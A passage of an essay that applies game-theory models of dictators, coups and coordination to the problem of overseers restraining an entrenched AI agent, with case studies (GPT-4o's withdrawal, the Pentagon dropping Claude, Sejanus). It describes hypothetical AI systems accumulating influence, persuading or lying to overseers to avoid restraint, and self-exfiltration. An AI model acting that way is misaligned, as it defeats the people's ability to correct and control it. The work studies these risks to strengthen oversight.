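2. His allies see what he is doing only imperfectly.
3. They can threaten a coup, which gives him a reason to hold back.
4. If he still manages to gain enough power, a coup would probably fail. The threat is then no longer credible, and he has little reason to hold back.

Svolik calls a dictatorship *contested* while the allies can still threaten the dictator, and *established* once they cannot.

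The allies can no longer credibly threaten to rebel once the dictator has gained enough power. Suppose that, like the two overseers in the earlier example, they will rebel only if they have at least a 40 percent chance of success. A coup initially has an 80 percent chance, and each increase in the dictator's power lowers it by 10 points. After four increases the chance is 40 percent, and the allies are indifferent between rebelling and not. After a fifth it is 30 percent, and they would not rebel even with proof that he had cheated them every time.

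How often the dictator gets that far depends on how often they notice his gains. If they notice each gain half the time, and rebel whenever they do, he makes five unnoticed gains in a row only 3 percent of the time. If they notice one in five, he does so 33 percent of the time. They could also rebel on weaker evidence, but then they would sometimes rebel against a dictator who had done nothing.

Svolik uses the model to explain why some dictators last much longer than others, and why power becomes highly concentrated in some dictatorships. Secrecy is probably only part of the explanation. When a dictator arrests a rival, the rest of his circle usually knows, but they may still do nothing because each hopes that somebody else will object.

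Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, examined more closely when the allies' threat is credible. In their model, the allies play a global game, in which each has a slightly different impression of what a challenger would give them for changing sides. An ally who stays loyal keeps her share of the benefits if the ruler survives and gets nothing if he falls. One who rebels receives what the challenger offers, minus a punishment if the rebellion fails.

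As in the earlier global games, an ally who is exactly undecided considers every level of support equally likely. If a rebellion needs 60 percent of the allies, she therefore thinks it has a 60 percent chance of failing. This gives a simple condition for joining:

challenger's offer > share of allies needed × (benefits of loyalty + punishment for failure)

Suppose the benefits and the punishment are each worth 1. The challenger has to offer more than 1 if the rebellion needs half the allies, and more than 1.8 if it needs nine in ten. If the ruler stops giving his allies their benefits, these figures fall to 0.5 and 0.9, which is why the threat of rebellion can make him keep his promises.

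For overseers, the challenger's offer is what a replacement system would provide, and the benefits of loyalty are what the agent provides now. The condition therefore covers dependence as well as entrenchment. It also suggests that a good replacement makes overseers more willing to act, even if they learn nothing new about the current agent.

Boix and Svolik argue that councils, legislatures and other regular meetings help a ruler's allies by making it easier to see whether he is keeping his side of the bargain. Without them, allies who receive less than they expected can't tell whether he has cheated them or the country has had a bad year. But the meetings help only while the allies could still rebel successfully, and rulers abandon them when power shifts far enough in their own favor. The monthly meeting without computers would thus be most useful early on, since later it might only confirm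 to overseers that they could no longer restrain the system.

There is some evidence for this. Boix and Svolik used the concentration of a country's exports and the end of the Cold War as rough measures of shifts in power between rulers and their allies. Both affected whether dictatorships had legislatures, in the direction the model predicted. These measures bear little resemblance to anything that happens on an oversight committee, but they at least test the theory on real cases.

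### Where the comparison with AI fits poorly

In the AI version of Svolik's model, the agent plays the dictator and the overseers play his allies. The overseers are formally in charge, but the model depends on who can remove whom. An agent that handles security and writes reports can use its position to gain influence, and its overseers see only part of what it does.

The comparison is weaker on motive. Svolik's dictator wants more power, whereas an AI system may gain influence without seeking it, because its overseers keep giving it more work. The overseers can watch and approve every step. A threat of rebellion would not prevent the system from gaining influence this way, because nobody has broken an agreement and there is nothing to punish.

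Overseers also have remedies that a dictator's allies lack. They can test an AI system in isolation, restore an earlier version or remove one permission at a time, whereas the allies can punish a dictator only by trying to overthrow him. Overseers can rely on courts and contracts, and they usually do not have to fear for their lives. They should therefore be able to act on weaker evidence than a dictator's allies would need.

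A dictator usually needs years to put his own people in charge of the army and the police, but a company can give an AI system access to every department in an afternoon. An agent that can copy itself may also go from contested to established in a single step, as Agent-4 nearly does when it lets hackers steal its weights. In that case, allies who expect several small warnings before the decisive one would not get them.

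### What overseers learn from a failed attempt

In Svolik's model, allies lose by waiting because the ruler grows stronger. The dynamic game of Angeletos and colleagues removes this disadvantage by keeping entrenchment, θ, constant. Players can attack repeatedly until they succeed. Each period, they receive new private information and learn whether earlier attempts failed.

A failed attempt makes overseers less willing to try again. If the attempt would have succeeded whenever θ was at most 0.45, its failure shows everyone that θ is higher. Each overseer also knows that the others have learned this, so even one whose own evidence suggests a weak agent expects less support next time. Without further information, nobody would try again.

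New information can make another attempt possible. Suppose, as in one of the earlier examples, that the cost of a failed attempt, c, is 0.4 and that overseers start with a shared estimate of θ of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.3. Each also has a private estimate with a standard error of 0.1. The true value is 0.55. The following figures come from solving the game's equations for this case:

| Stage | Standard error of private estimates | What can happen |
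|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0.10 | 14% join, and it fails because it needed 55% |
| Calm | 0.05 | No attempt is possible |
| Crisis | 0.04 | If overseers expect an attempt, 63% join and it succeeds |

The agent is equally entrenched in the first and last rows. The overseers initially overestimated how hard it was to remove, and they needed enough private evidence to outweigh both that belief and the discouragement of having failed. Even then, they will all stay quiet if each expects the others to, so the attempt may come that month, a year later or never.

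If an attempt in the crisis stage also fails, another calm follows while overseers collect more evidence. Calm and crisis can alternate indefinitely, and the calm lasts longer when evidence arrives slowly. With c at 0.4 and the same cautious starting opinion, an agent whose entrenchment is above 0.6 will survive any number of attempts. Angeletos and colleagues conclude that the strength of a regime may predict whether it will fall but not when. Overseers who will eventually restrain an agent may therefore not do so in time.

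Overseers who start out overconfident do worse. If their shared estimate is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the first attempt succeeds for entrenchment θ up to 0.74. If it fails, they know that θ is higher, and they will not try again however much further private evidence they receive.

Angeletos and colleagues also consider several changes to the game:

- **Public news.** A bad enough report on the agent can end a period of calm at once.
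- **Visible support.** If people can see how many joined a failed attempt, a narrow failure may encourage them to try again immediately.
- **Changing entrenchment.** A visible shock, such as the arrival of a cheap replacement, can weaken the agent enough to make an attempt certain.
- **A higher cost of failure.** A regime can prevent attacks by making them more expensive, but as people become better informed it may have to keep raising the cost. In the end it may only postpone the crisis.

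A central bank that adopts a costly policy to defend its currency may only postpone an attack, but postponement may be enough for an agent that is still growing.

The game is too favorable to overseers in other ways. Those who join a failed attempt lose c but keep their vote for the next period. In practice they may lose their seats, which could leave the next attempt without the most determined opponents. The agent in the game also doesn't respond to a failed attempt, whereas a real one could find out who had joined and how they had communicated.

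### Letting others go first

An overseer may also wait to see who else acts. Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, ask whether a group does better when its members can wait. In their model, people face a task of uncertain difficulty, and each has a private estimate of how difficult it is. In the first round, they can join or wait. Those who waited then see how many joined and get one more chance to join.

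Each early joiner receives the share of the group that joined in either round, minus the difficulty. Late joiners receive a fraction of that amount, γ (gamma). If everyone joins and the difficulty is 0.6, each early joiner gets 0.4, and with γ = 0.8 each late joiner gets 0.32. If only half the group joins, each early joiner loses 0.1. People who never join get nothing.

Park and colleagues prove that, in a finite group, giving people the option to wait leads more of them to join overall if late joiners lose enough of the reward. Those who move early can count on others to follow, and the smaller reward for joining late discourages waiting.

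In an infinitely large group, those who waited can work out the difficulty exactly from the share of people who joined early, so they know whether the task would be worthwhile if everybody joined. If it would, they all join. For example, when private estimates have a standard error of 0.1 and γ is 0.8, people join in the first round if they estimate the difficulty at up to about 0.83. Without a second round, they would join only if they estimated it at up to about 0.52.

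The higher γ is, the less people lose by joining late, so fewer join in the first round. Park and colleagues show that the option to wait makes the group better off if late joiners lose enough, however inaccurate the private estimates are. It also helps at any given γ if the estimates are accurate enough. It can hurt the group only when people are poorly informed and lose little by joining late, because too many then put off a decision they could have made at once.

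The results depend heavily on Park and colleagues' assumption that, in the second round, those who waited will coordinate on the best outcome available, so they all join if success is possible. This assumes away much of the overseers' problem. If each person who waited expected the others to hold back, she would join only if enough people had already joined to succeed without her.

The model also assumes that the task gets no harder between the rounds. If an agent's entrenchment rose by 0.2 while people waited, even unanimous action in the second round would succeed only if entrenchment had started at 0.8 or less. The model's crowd is also infinite. In a committee of five, if one member acts and the other four wait, they learn something about her but not much about the agent.

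Overseers could still use the idea in a single meeting. They could vote on restraint, announce how many were in favor, and immediately let the others add their votes. To give people a reason not to wait, they could let those who voted for restraint in the first round choose the replacement system. They would only have to trust the agent not to act during the few minutes between rounds.

### A worked example

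Suppose overseers distrust an agent but do not yet have enough evidence to act, and the agent grows more entrenched while they collect it. The following example uses invented numbers and treats each month as a new static game, in which restraint succeeds if entrenchment is no higher than the cutoff, 1 − c.

Entrenchment starts at 0.30 and the cutoff at 0.20, so an attempt would fail at first. The cutoff rises by 0.08 each month as new evidence makes it safer to join, perhaps because colleagues no longer punish people who criticize the agent. The table compares an agent whose entrenchment rises by 0.05 a month with one whose entrenchment rises by 0.10.

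| Month | Cutoff | Slower agent (θ) | Faster agent (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

The cutoff starts 0.10 below entrenchment. With the slower agent, the gap shrinks by 0.03 a month, so action becomes possible after 0.10/0.03, or about 3.3 months. Waiting is the right policy here because an earlier attempt would fail.

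With the faster agent, the overseers fall another 0.02 behind each month, and action never becomes possible. After seven months, entrenchment passes 1 and even unanimous action fails. Yet the evidence improves just as quickly as in the other case, so a committee that looked only at the evidence would think things were going well in both.

Small differences in how fast entrenchment grows greatly affect when overseers can act. If it rises by 0.06 a month, they can act after 5 months. If it rises by 0.07, they have to wait 10 months, and by then they need everybody to take part. If it rises any faster, they can never act, because the cutoff cannot go above 1.

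Preparation helps most at the start. If the company had protected people who propose a halt, lowering c from 0.8 to 0.7, the cutoff would have started at 0.30 and the overseers could have restrained either agent immediately. By month 6, the same change would no longer be enough to restrain the faster agent, because the gap would have grown from 0.10 to 0.22.

The example leaves out foresight. Overseers who foresee what the last column shows would be foolish to wait until month 7, but they may still wait, because in a large group no single person's decision changes the outcome, and someone who joins a hopeless attempt in month 1 still loses c. Foresight is more useful to a small committee, whose members can agree to act together now because they will be weaker later.

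It also assumes that overseers know both rates, which they probably won't. An agent that hides its influence will look like the slower one. Real evidence also rarely improves by the same amount every month. The committee may learn almost nothing until an accident happens and then learn a great deal at once, perhaps after the agent has become too entrenched to restrain.

### The case for patience

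If overseers move too early, they may fail and make the next attempt harder, as in the dynamic global game. They may also succeed in restraining a system that was safe.

Waiting for more evidence can make overseers much less likely to restrain a safe system by mistake. Suppose one system in 20 is dangerous, and a monthly test flags 60 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones. After one warning, the chance that the system is dangerous is only 24 percent, so overseers who act at that point will usually restrain a safe system. The chance rises to 65 percent after two warnings in two months, and to 92 percent after three.

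Repeated tests, like the overseers' votes, help only if they do not all make the same mistake. A committee that insisted on three warnings in a row would miss most dangers.

Mistakes can also discredit later warnings. Suppose a false alarm leads the overseer's colleagues to believe that her test flags 30 percent of safe systems instead of 10 percent. After her next warning, they will put the chance of danger at 10 percent instead of 24 percent. They may be right to discount the warning, but they will do so even when the danger is real.

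Even successful removals can discourage people from trying again. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes a model by Adam Meirowitz and Joshua Tucker in which people overthrow one government after another without getting a better one. They may conclude that the problem lies with their whole society and stop trying. A committee that replaced three AI systems in a year and found similar warning signs in each might likewise decide that all AI systems have them and see no point in replacing the fourth.

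Suspicion can also provoke the conflict that people fear. In *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, Luo (2023) studies a ruler and an opposition that divide the spoils of government while the ruler looks for chances to become stronger. The opposition has opportunities to fight, but they become rarer as the ruler's power grows.

Suppose, in a simplified version, that the winner of a fight takes everything but loses a tenth of it in the fighting. If the two sides are evenly matched, a fight is worth 0.45 to each, so both would rather split everything equally in peace. But if the ruler could raise her chance of winning to 90 percent, a fight would be worth only 0.09 to the opposition, and she could cut its share to that. An opposition that expects this has good reason to fight now, and a ruler who expects a fight has good reason to become as strong as she can first. Each then does what the other expected,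 although both would have preferred peace.

An AI system that values its continued operation might reason like this ruler. If it expects its overseers to restrain it at the first opportunity whatever it does, it gains nothing by behaving well. Luo finds that the two sides can sometimes avoid conflict if the ruler keeps her power below a certain level and the opposition will reliably fight if she exceeds it. A trigger could similarly help avoid conflict with an AI system by making clear which conduct will lead to restraint and which won't. This works only if the system responds to incentives and its overseers would carry out the threat.

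Luo's result gives less support for waiting when the AI system is very capable. In the model, a ruler who could eventually become almost certain to win cannot credibly promise to stop growing stronger, so sharing power is impossible. Communication reduces mutual suspicion, but it also makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to restraint, presumably because she can talk her way out of punishment after breaking her promise. A system more persuasive than its overseers would be very good at avoiding punishment this way.

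Overseers can make waiting safer by not letting the agent grow while they investigate. In the worked example, suppose refusing it any new permissions from the start keeps entrenchment at 0.30. The cutoff then reaches 0.30 after 1.25 months, even for the agent they could otherwise never have restrained. Overseers may agree to a freeze on permissions more easily than to a shutdown, since they don't have to decide whether the agent is dangerous or give up anything it already does for them. But an agent that advises them every day can become more influential without any new permissions.

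## How an AI system's influence weakens the will to restrain it

The overseers in these models want to restrain the agent and are unsure only whether it is safe to try. An agent that works with them every day may also change what they want. It may persuade them that it is harmless, they may grow fond of it, or they may come to need its work. Only persuasion requires effort from the agent, since people can grow attached to a program that has no aims, and a company can depend on one.

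### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human trying to persuade them. The researchers did not tell them which it was. Participants then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics.

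The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Most of the debaters later returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI beat them |
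|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it could supply. It answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

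In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Most of these effects wore off. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

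These participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger about public policy, so the results apply only partly to trained overseers. An overseer knows that she is dealing with an AI, can have an auditor check what it tells her, and hears colleagues argue the other side. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points with better-informed participants and 7.0 with less-informed ones, which suggests that expertise would reduce the advantage but not remove it.

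Overseers are more exposed in other ways. They talk to the agent for months, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. The researchers also caution that AI might not be more persuasive than a human whom the audience already knows and trusts. That could help a colleague who is worried about the agent, but an agent that has served a committee well for a year may have earned the same kind of trust. The researchers instructed their AI systems to persuade, so the experiments do not show whether a system would try to persuade people for its own ends.

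Even modest persuasion could decide a close vote. Suppose restraining an AI agent takes six votes out of ten, and each overseer independently has a 60 percent chance of voting for restraint. The vote succeeds 63 percent of the time. If the agent lowers each overseer's chance to 50 percent, the vote succeeds only 38 percent of the time. If each overseer instead starts at 80 percent, the same ten-point reduction lowers the vote's chance of success only from 97 percent to 85 percent. An agent therefore gains most from persuasion while the evidence against it is still ambiguous.

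### Advice that is usually right

In Rushing's example, an AI system lies to a politician about a loyal adviser, and the politician misses the lie because the system's other advice is so good. Rushing therefore thinks people are wrong to picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch. Overseers would be right to trust such a system nearly all the time.

Suppose an overseer receives 200 surprising claims from an AI system in a year, and 198 are true. If she rejects them all, she will be right about two and wrong about the rest. She would do better to save her suspicion for claims that affect the system's own position, such as a report that clears it of wrongdoing or discredits one of its critics.

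Rushing considers several objections. One is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to influence them, but legislative staff already use it to summarize bills and prepare for debates. Another is that people are stubborn about things they have reason not to believe. Rushing agrees that no AI is likely to convince anybody that 1 + 1 = 3, but thinks it would only need to make people accept something slightly outside normal opinion. Stubbornness may even help a useful system avoid restraint, because its overseers would like to believe it is safe.

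Rushing doubts that the people harmed by a lie will bring out the truth by speaking up, and points to how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. Those executives made their living from cigarettes, so the example is weak evidence about people in general, but it does fit directors whose company makes its money from the agent. Rushing thinks that even if a rival AI exposed the lie, officials might side with either system, distrust both, or dismiss the matter as a glitch.

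Hackenburg and colleagues found that their participants could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which supports part of this argument. Their results do not show that AI can make most people act on a slightly crazy belief. Rushing expects much more capable systems to do that, and no experiment on today's models can settle whether they will.

### Whether a defender can spot manipulation

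Overseers could ask a second AI system to warn them when the agent is manipulating them. Researchers disagree about how well this would work. Optimists think that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one, because an agent that chooses a message for its effect has to predict that effect, and an equally capable system could make the same prediction.

Skeptics reply that a defender may be able to predict that a message will change someone's mind, but not whether the change will be for the worse, since good arguments change minds too. If the message contains a factual error, the defender can point it out. But if an overseer is deciding how much risk her company should accept, the right answer may not be known, so neither she nor the defender can tell whether the agent has misled her or taught her something. A defender that flagged every unexpected change of opinion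 would also discourage people from changing their minds for good reasons.

Optimists argue that manipulation would become noticeable over time, because the errors would keep favoring the same conclusion. This is only partly reassuring, because sound evidence for a true conclusion also keeps favoring the same conclusion.

The optimists seem to have the better case on factual questions, such as whether the agent contacted an outside server, and decisions about restraint often depend on these questions. But their argument requires a defender that is as capable as the agent and loyal to the overseers, and a committee that distrusts its best system may not have one.

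### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Users began protesting within hours. Some had relied on GPT-4o for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a popular post in which a user credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced that GPT-4o would return, and paying customers could soon choose it again. He said it was "a mistake" to withdraw models that people used in their work so suddenly.

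Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, for example by describing it as a companion, about 13 percent expressed dependence on it for work, and about a third expressed one or both. These are shares of posts, which came from only 381 accounts, an average of almost four each.

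Lai also looked at what turned private grievances into a collective protest. Among posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, 28 percent contained demands for rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15 percent of other posts. The figure was 52 percent among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, but there were only 31 of those. Posts about lost choice did not contain noticeably more grief. Many protesters apparently objected to how OpenAI had made the decision as well as to what they had lost.

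The study covers nine days, one platform and one language, and everyone in it had used a protest hashtag. People who post in public may also exaggerate their feelings. The study therefore cannot show how many of ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users were attached to GPT-4o.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure may be low partly because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers.

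Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number of people still using GPT-4o daily at perhaps 100,000. Users protested again, sending thousands of messages during a live podcast with Altman. Some tried to recreate the model through OpenAI's service for software developers, where it was still available. This time OpenAI did not give in and removed the model from ChatGPT as planned.

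The campaign for GPT-4o came from its users rather than the model. OpenAI was updating a product, so its reversal in August does not show that it would have kept a system it considered dangerous. But people with no formal authority changed the company's decision within three days. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several GPT models, mentions a researcher who warned that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, and who regarded such attachment as a safety concern in itself. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) considers why companies might keep such a model for longer than is technically best.

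The second retirement suggests that attachment is easier to overcome when people have advance notice and an alternative. OpenAI gave users no real warning in August. In January it gave them two weeks' notice, and by then most had already moved to newer models. Attachment still delayed the withdrawal by six months, which would be a long time if the system were dangerous and gaining influence.

A replacement model may do the same work but lack the personality that users were attached to. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, an OpenAI developer said the company could not recreate GPT-4o's personality even if it tried, because a model's personality depends partly on chance in training.

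Lai studied customers, but if overseers became attached to an AI system, that would directly affect their votes. Rushing mentions a senior American general who said he and "Chat" had become "really close lately".

### What the Pentagon lost with Claude

The US military is a large, recent example of an organization giving up an AI system it relied on. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude. The cause was this contract dispute, not distrust of the model's behavior.

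The Reuters report *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Military Times, 2026) describes the first weeks. Staff who had used Claude to search large datasets did some of this by hand in Excel. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift through data. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately replaced Claude slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. Others complied because, as one official explained, "no one wants to end their career over this".

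Hegseth could give the order alone, but he needed many people to help carry it out, and some of them thought it was stupid. In this sense, Claude was more entrenched than one would expect from the chain of command. The threat to people's careers favored restraint in this case, because staff risked punishment for keeping the system. Overseers who act without such an order risk punishment for opposing the system instead.

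The exemption rules also helped, because anyone who wanted to keep the system had to show that they could not do without it. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a unit could keep Claude only for critical work for which "no viable alternative exists", and only the department's chief information officer could approve an exemption.

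Accounts of the removal conflict. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated on September 10 that about 90 percent of the move off Anthropic was complete, and said that Maven, the military's main platform for intelligence data, had switched months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon announced on October 5 that it had stopped using Claude. But sources told the BBC that Claude was part of Maven and was still in use the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). By the Pentagon's account, the removal took more than seven months and missed Hegseth's deadline by over five weeks.

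How much the military lost in the end is unclear. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, much faster than both. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that the technology chief of Palantir, which runs Maven, also denied that the change had hindered operations. Both men had reasons to understate the damage, and staff who liked Claude had reasons to exaggerate it.

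One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the gap on features the government's platform lacked, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison does not show that Claude was better than the models that replaced it.

When the Pentagon made the change, competitors' models were available, the order came from the top, and the AI system did nothing to prevent its removal. A committee trying to restrain a hostile agent might have none of these advantages.

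### Whether people keep the skills

If overseers came to distrust every comparable AI system, people would have to take over the work themselves, and they might do it less well than they did before using AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors whose clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop.

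Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI, over 5,013 examinations. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped using it. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterward. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian trial had too few doctors to rule out a fall to about 23 percent among the experienced ones, though the studies counted slightly different growths.

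Results from experiments on simpler tasks are also mixed. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Those who had AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse, and gave up more often, than those who never had it. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomized experiment, found no sign that using AI harmed people's later work without it. Less educated participants did slightly better.

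These experiments lasted a single session, so they provide little evidence about staff who have relied on a system for years. The larger problem may be people who never learn the work. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that loss of skills is a neglected risk of AI, cites a study in which people with AI assistance ended up worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used the AI passively. In ten years, an organization that hires such people may have nobody who can do the work without the system.

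Managers may not notice how much their staff depend on the AI while everyone still has it. The logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's results with AI consistently overstated how well they would later do alone. An organization can learn how well its staff work without the AI only by having them do so.

### Keeping an independent judgment

Overseers need some information that has not passed through the agent. One official told Vincent that team members must run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. This may well improve the work, but it removes the official's last source of information that has not passed through AI. A safer rule would have some analysts work from original documents and report directly to the overseers.

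Rushing recommends placing AI systems where they can catch each other's lies, having outside researchers test whether models are truthful, and not giving copies of a system across a government a large shared memory. Overseers could also limit how much the agent may submit before a vote, for example to two pages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI kept its advantage over the coached debaters until it was limited to human length and speed. Even then it was as persuasive as they were, so the agent's critics would need equal space.

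A substitute is most useful if it is already doing some of the work. Michael thinks the Pentagon's reliance on a single model was a mistake whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic. A company that gives a tenth of its work to a second system will have certified that system and trained people to use it before it needs to switch. The substitute can be less capable, as long as it keeps essential services going. It should not depend on the agent's code or advice, or the company may have to give up both systems at once.

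Overseers can protect their own judgment by writing down what they think before they read the system's analysis. They will then at least notice when it changes their minds, and can ask whether it gave them a good reason. They could also decide some ordinary matters without the system every few months, to keep in practice and learn how much they rely on it. They should always leave the system out of decisions about whether to restrain it, because a system that is right about nearly everything else may still have a reason to mislead them about that.

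## How rulers and colleagues dealt with subordinates who had grown powerful

Rulers have long had to decide what to do about powerful advisers without those advisers' help. Some had to plan to remove a minister or commander who controlled the ruler's guards and knew what everyone around the ruler was saying. Chroniclers mostly recorded the dramatic cases, so nobody can use them to estimate how often people act in time. They are better evidence of how people managed to act and what stopped those who failed.

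### The emperor and the commander of his guard

Lucius Aelius Sejanus commanded the Praetorian Guard, the troops who protected the Roman emperor Tiberius. He moved its 10,000 men from barracks across Rome into one camp on the edge of the city, and so controlled the only significant military force in Italy. In AD 26, rocks fell on the emperor's party as it dined in a cave by the sea. Soldiers found Sejanus on his hands and knees, shielding Tiberius with his body, and Tiberius trusted him completely from then on. The next year the emperor settled on the island of Capri, and Sejanus became the main link between him and Rome. Champlin (2012) points out in *Seianus Augustus* that Sejanus held no official power until the last year of his life, because he commanded the guard as the emperor's private agent.

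Cassius Dio writes in *Roman History, 58* that Tiberius's companions told Sejanus everything the emperor said and did, while nobody told Tiberius what Sejanus did. Prison, exile and treason trials had removed many of the relatives who might have warned Tiberius. Senators competed to be seen at Sejanus's door and worried about being among the last to arrive. They did not know what Tiberius wanted, so they privately looked to their own safety while flattering Sejanus in public. The senators were in the same position as overseers who praise an AI system because everyone else does.

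Tiberius became alarmed when he learned that senators were treating Sejanus as the real emperor. He could not act openly, because the guard was loyal to Sejanus, its commander. Instead he made Sejanus consul, Rome's highest regular office, and wrote of him as "my Sejanus". Then he spent months sending Rome contradictory letters, in which he claimed sometimes to be dying and sometimes to be about to arrive, and alternately praised and criticized Sejanus. In Dio's account, these letters kept Sejanus from becoming either frightened or confident enough to rebel.

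The letters also let Tiberius find out what other people thought. When he honored his young relative Gaius, later the emperor Caligula, and hinted that Gaius would succeed him, the crowds were delighted and Sejanus lost heart. Tiberius left Sejanus's titles out of a letter, stopped the prosecution of one of his enemies and banned sacrifices to living men, which Sejanus had been receiving. People began to visibly avoid being alone with Sejanus. This finally convinced Tiberius that he had enough support to attack.

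Each of these signals was public, so Romans learned something from it about what other Romans now knew. Tiberius could also have explained any of them away, so he risked little if the attempt failed. But the method was slow, and Dio writes that Sejanus came to regret not having rebelled while he was consul, when he might have won.

On October 18, 31, Tiberius acted through an officer called Macro, whom he had secretly appointed to command the guard. Macro entered Rome at night and gave his instructions to one of the two consuls and to Laco, the commander of the night watch. He kept them from the other consul, who supported Sejanus. At dawn he met Sejanus outside the temple where the Senate was gathering and told him in confidence that he had brought him the tribunician power, which would have made him co-ruler of the empire. Sejanus hurried inside. Macro then showed the guards his commission,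 promised them a reward from the emperor and sent them back to their camp. He posted the night watch around the temple and handed over a letter from Tiberius. Before it was read, he left for the camp to prevent a mutiny.

The long letter mixed unrelated business with mild complaints about Sejanus, and only at the end asked the Senate to hold him under guard. Senators who had been cheering him started to move away from his seat. Sejanus stayed where he was because each complaint seemed minor. When the consul ordered him to come forward, he was so unused to taking orders that he asked, "Me? You are calling me?" Sejanus had many friends and relatives in the Senate, so instead of risking a full vote, the consul asked one senator whether to imprison him and treated the answer as enough. Later that day the senators saw that the crowds were hostile and the guards were not nearby, so they met again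 and condemned him to death.

Tiberius had also prepared for failure. He kept ships ready for his escape, and some people said he had told Macro to proclaim an imprisoned member of the imperial family emperor if there was an uprising.

After Sejanus's fall, crowds killed his followers, and the guards, insulted that the emperor had trusted the night watch over them, burned and looted. The authorities executed his children. Senators prosecuted people for having voted him honors, although many of the accusers had flattered him just as eagerly. They soon flattered Macro and Laco with honors too, but both men declined them. Romans had blamed Sejanus for the emperor's cruelty, but it continued without him.

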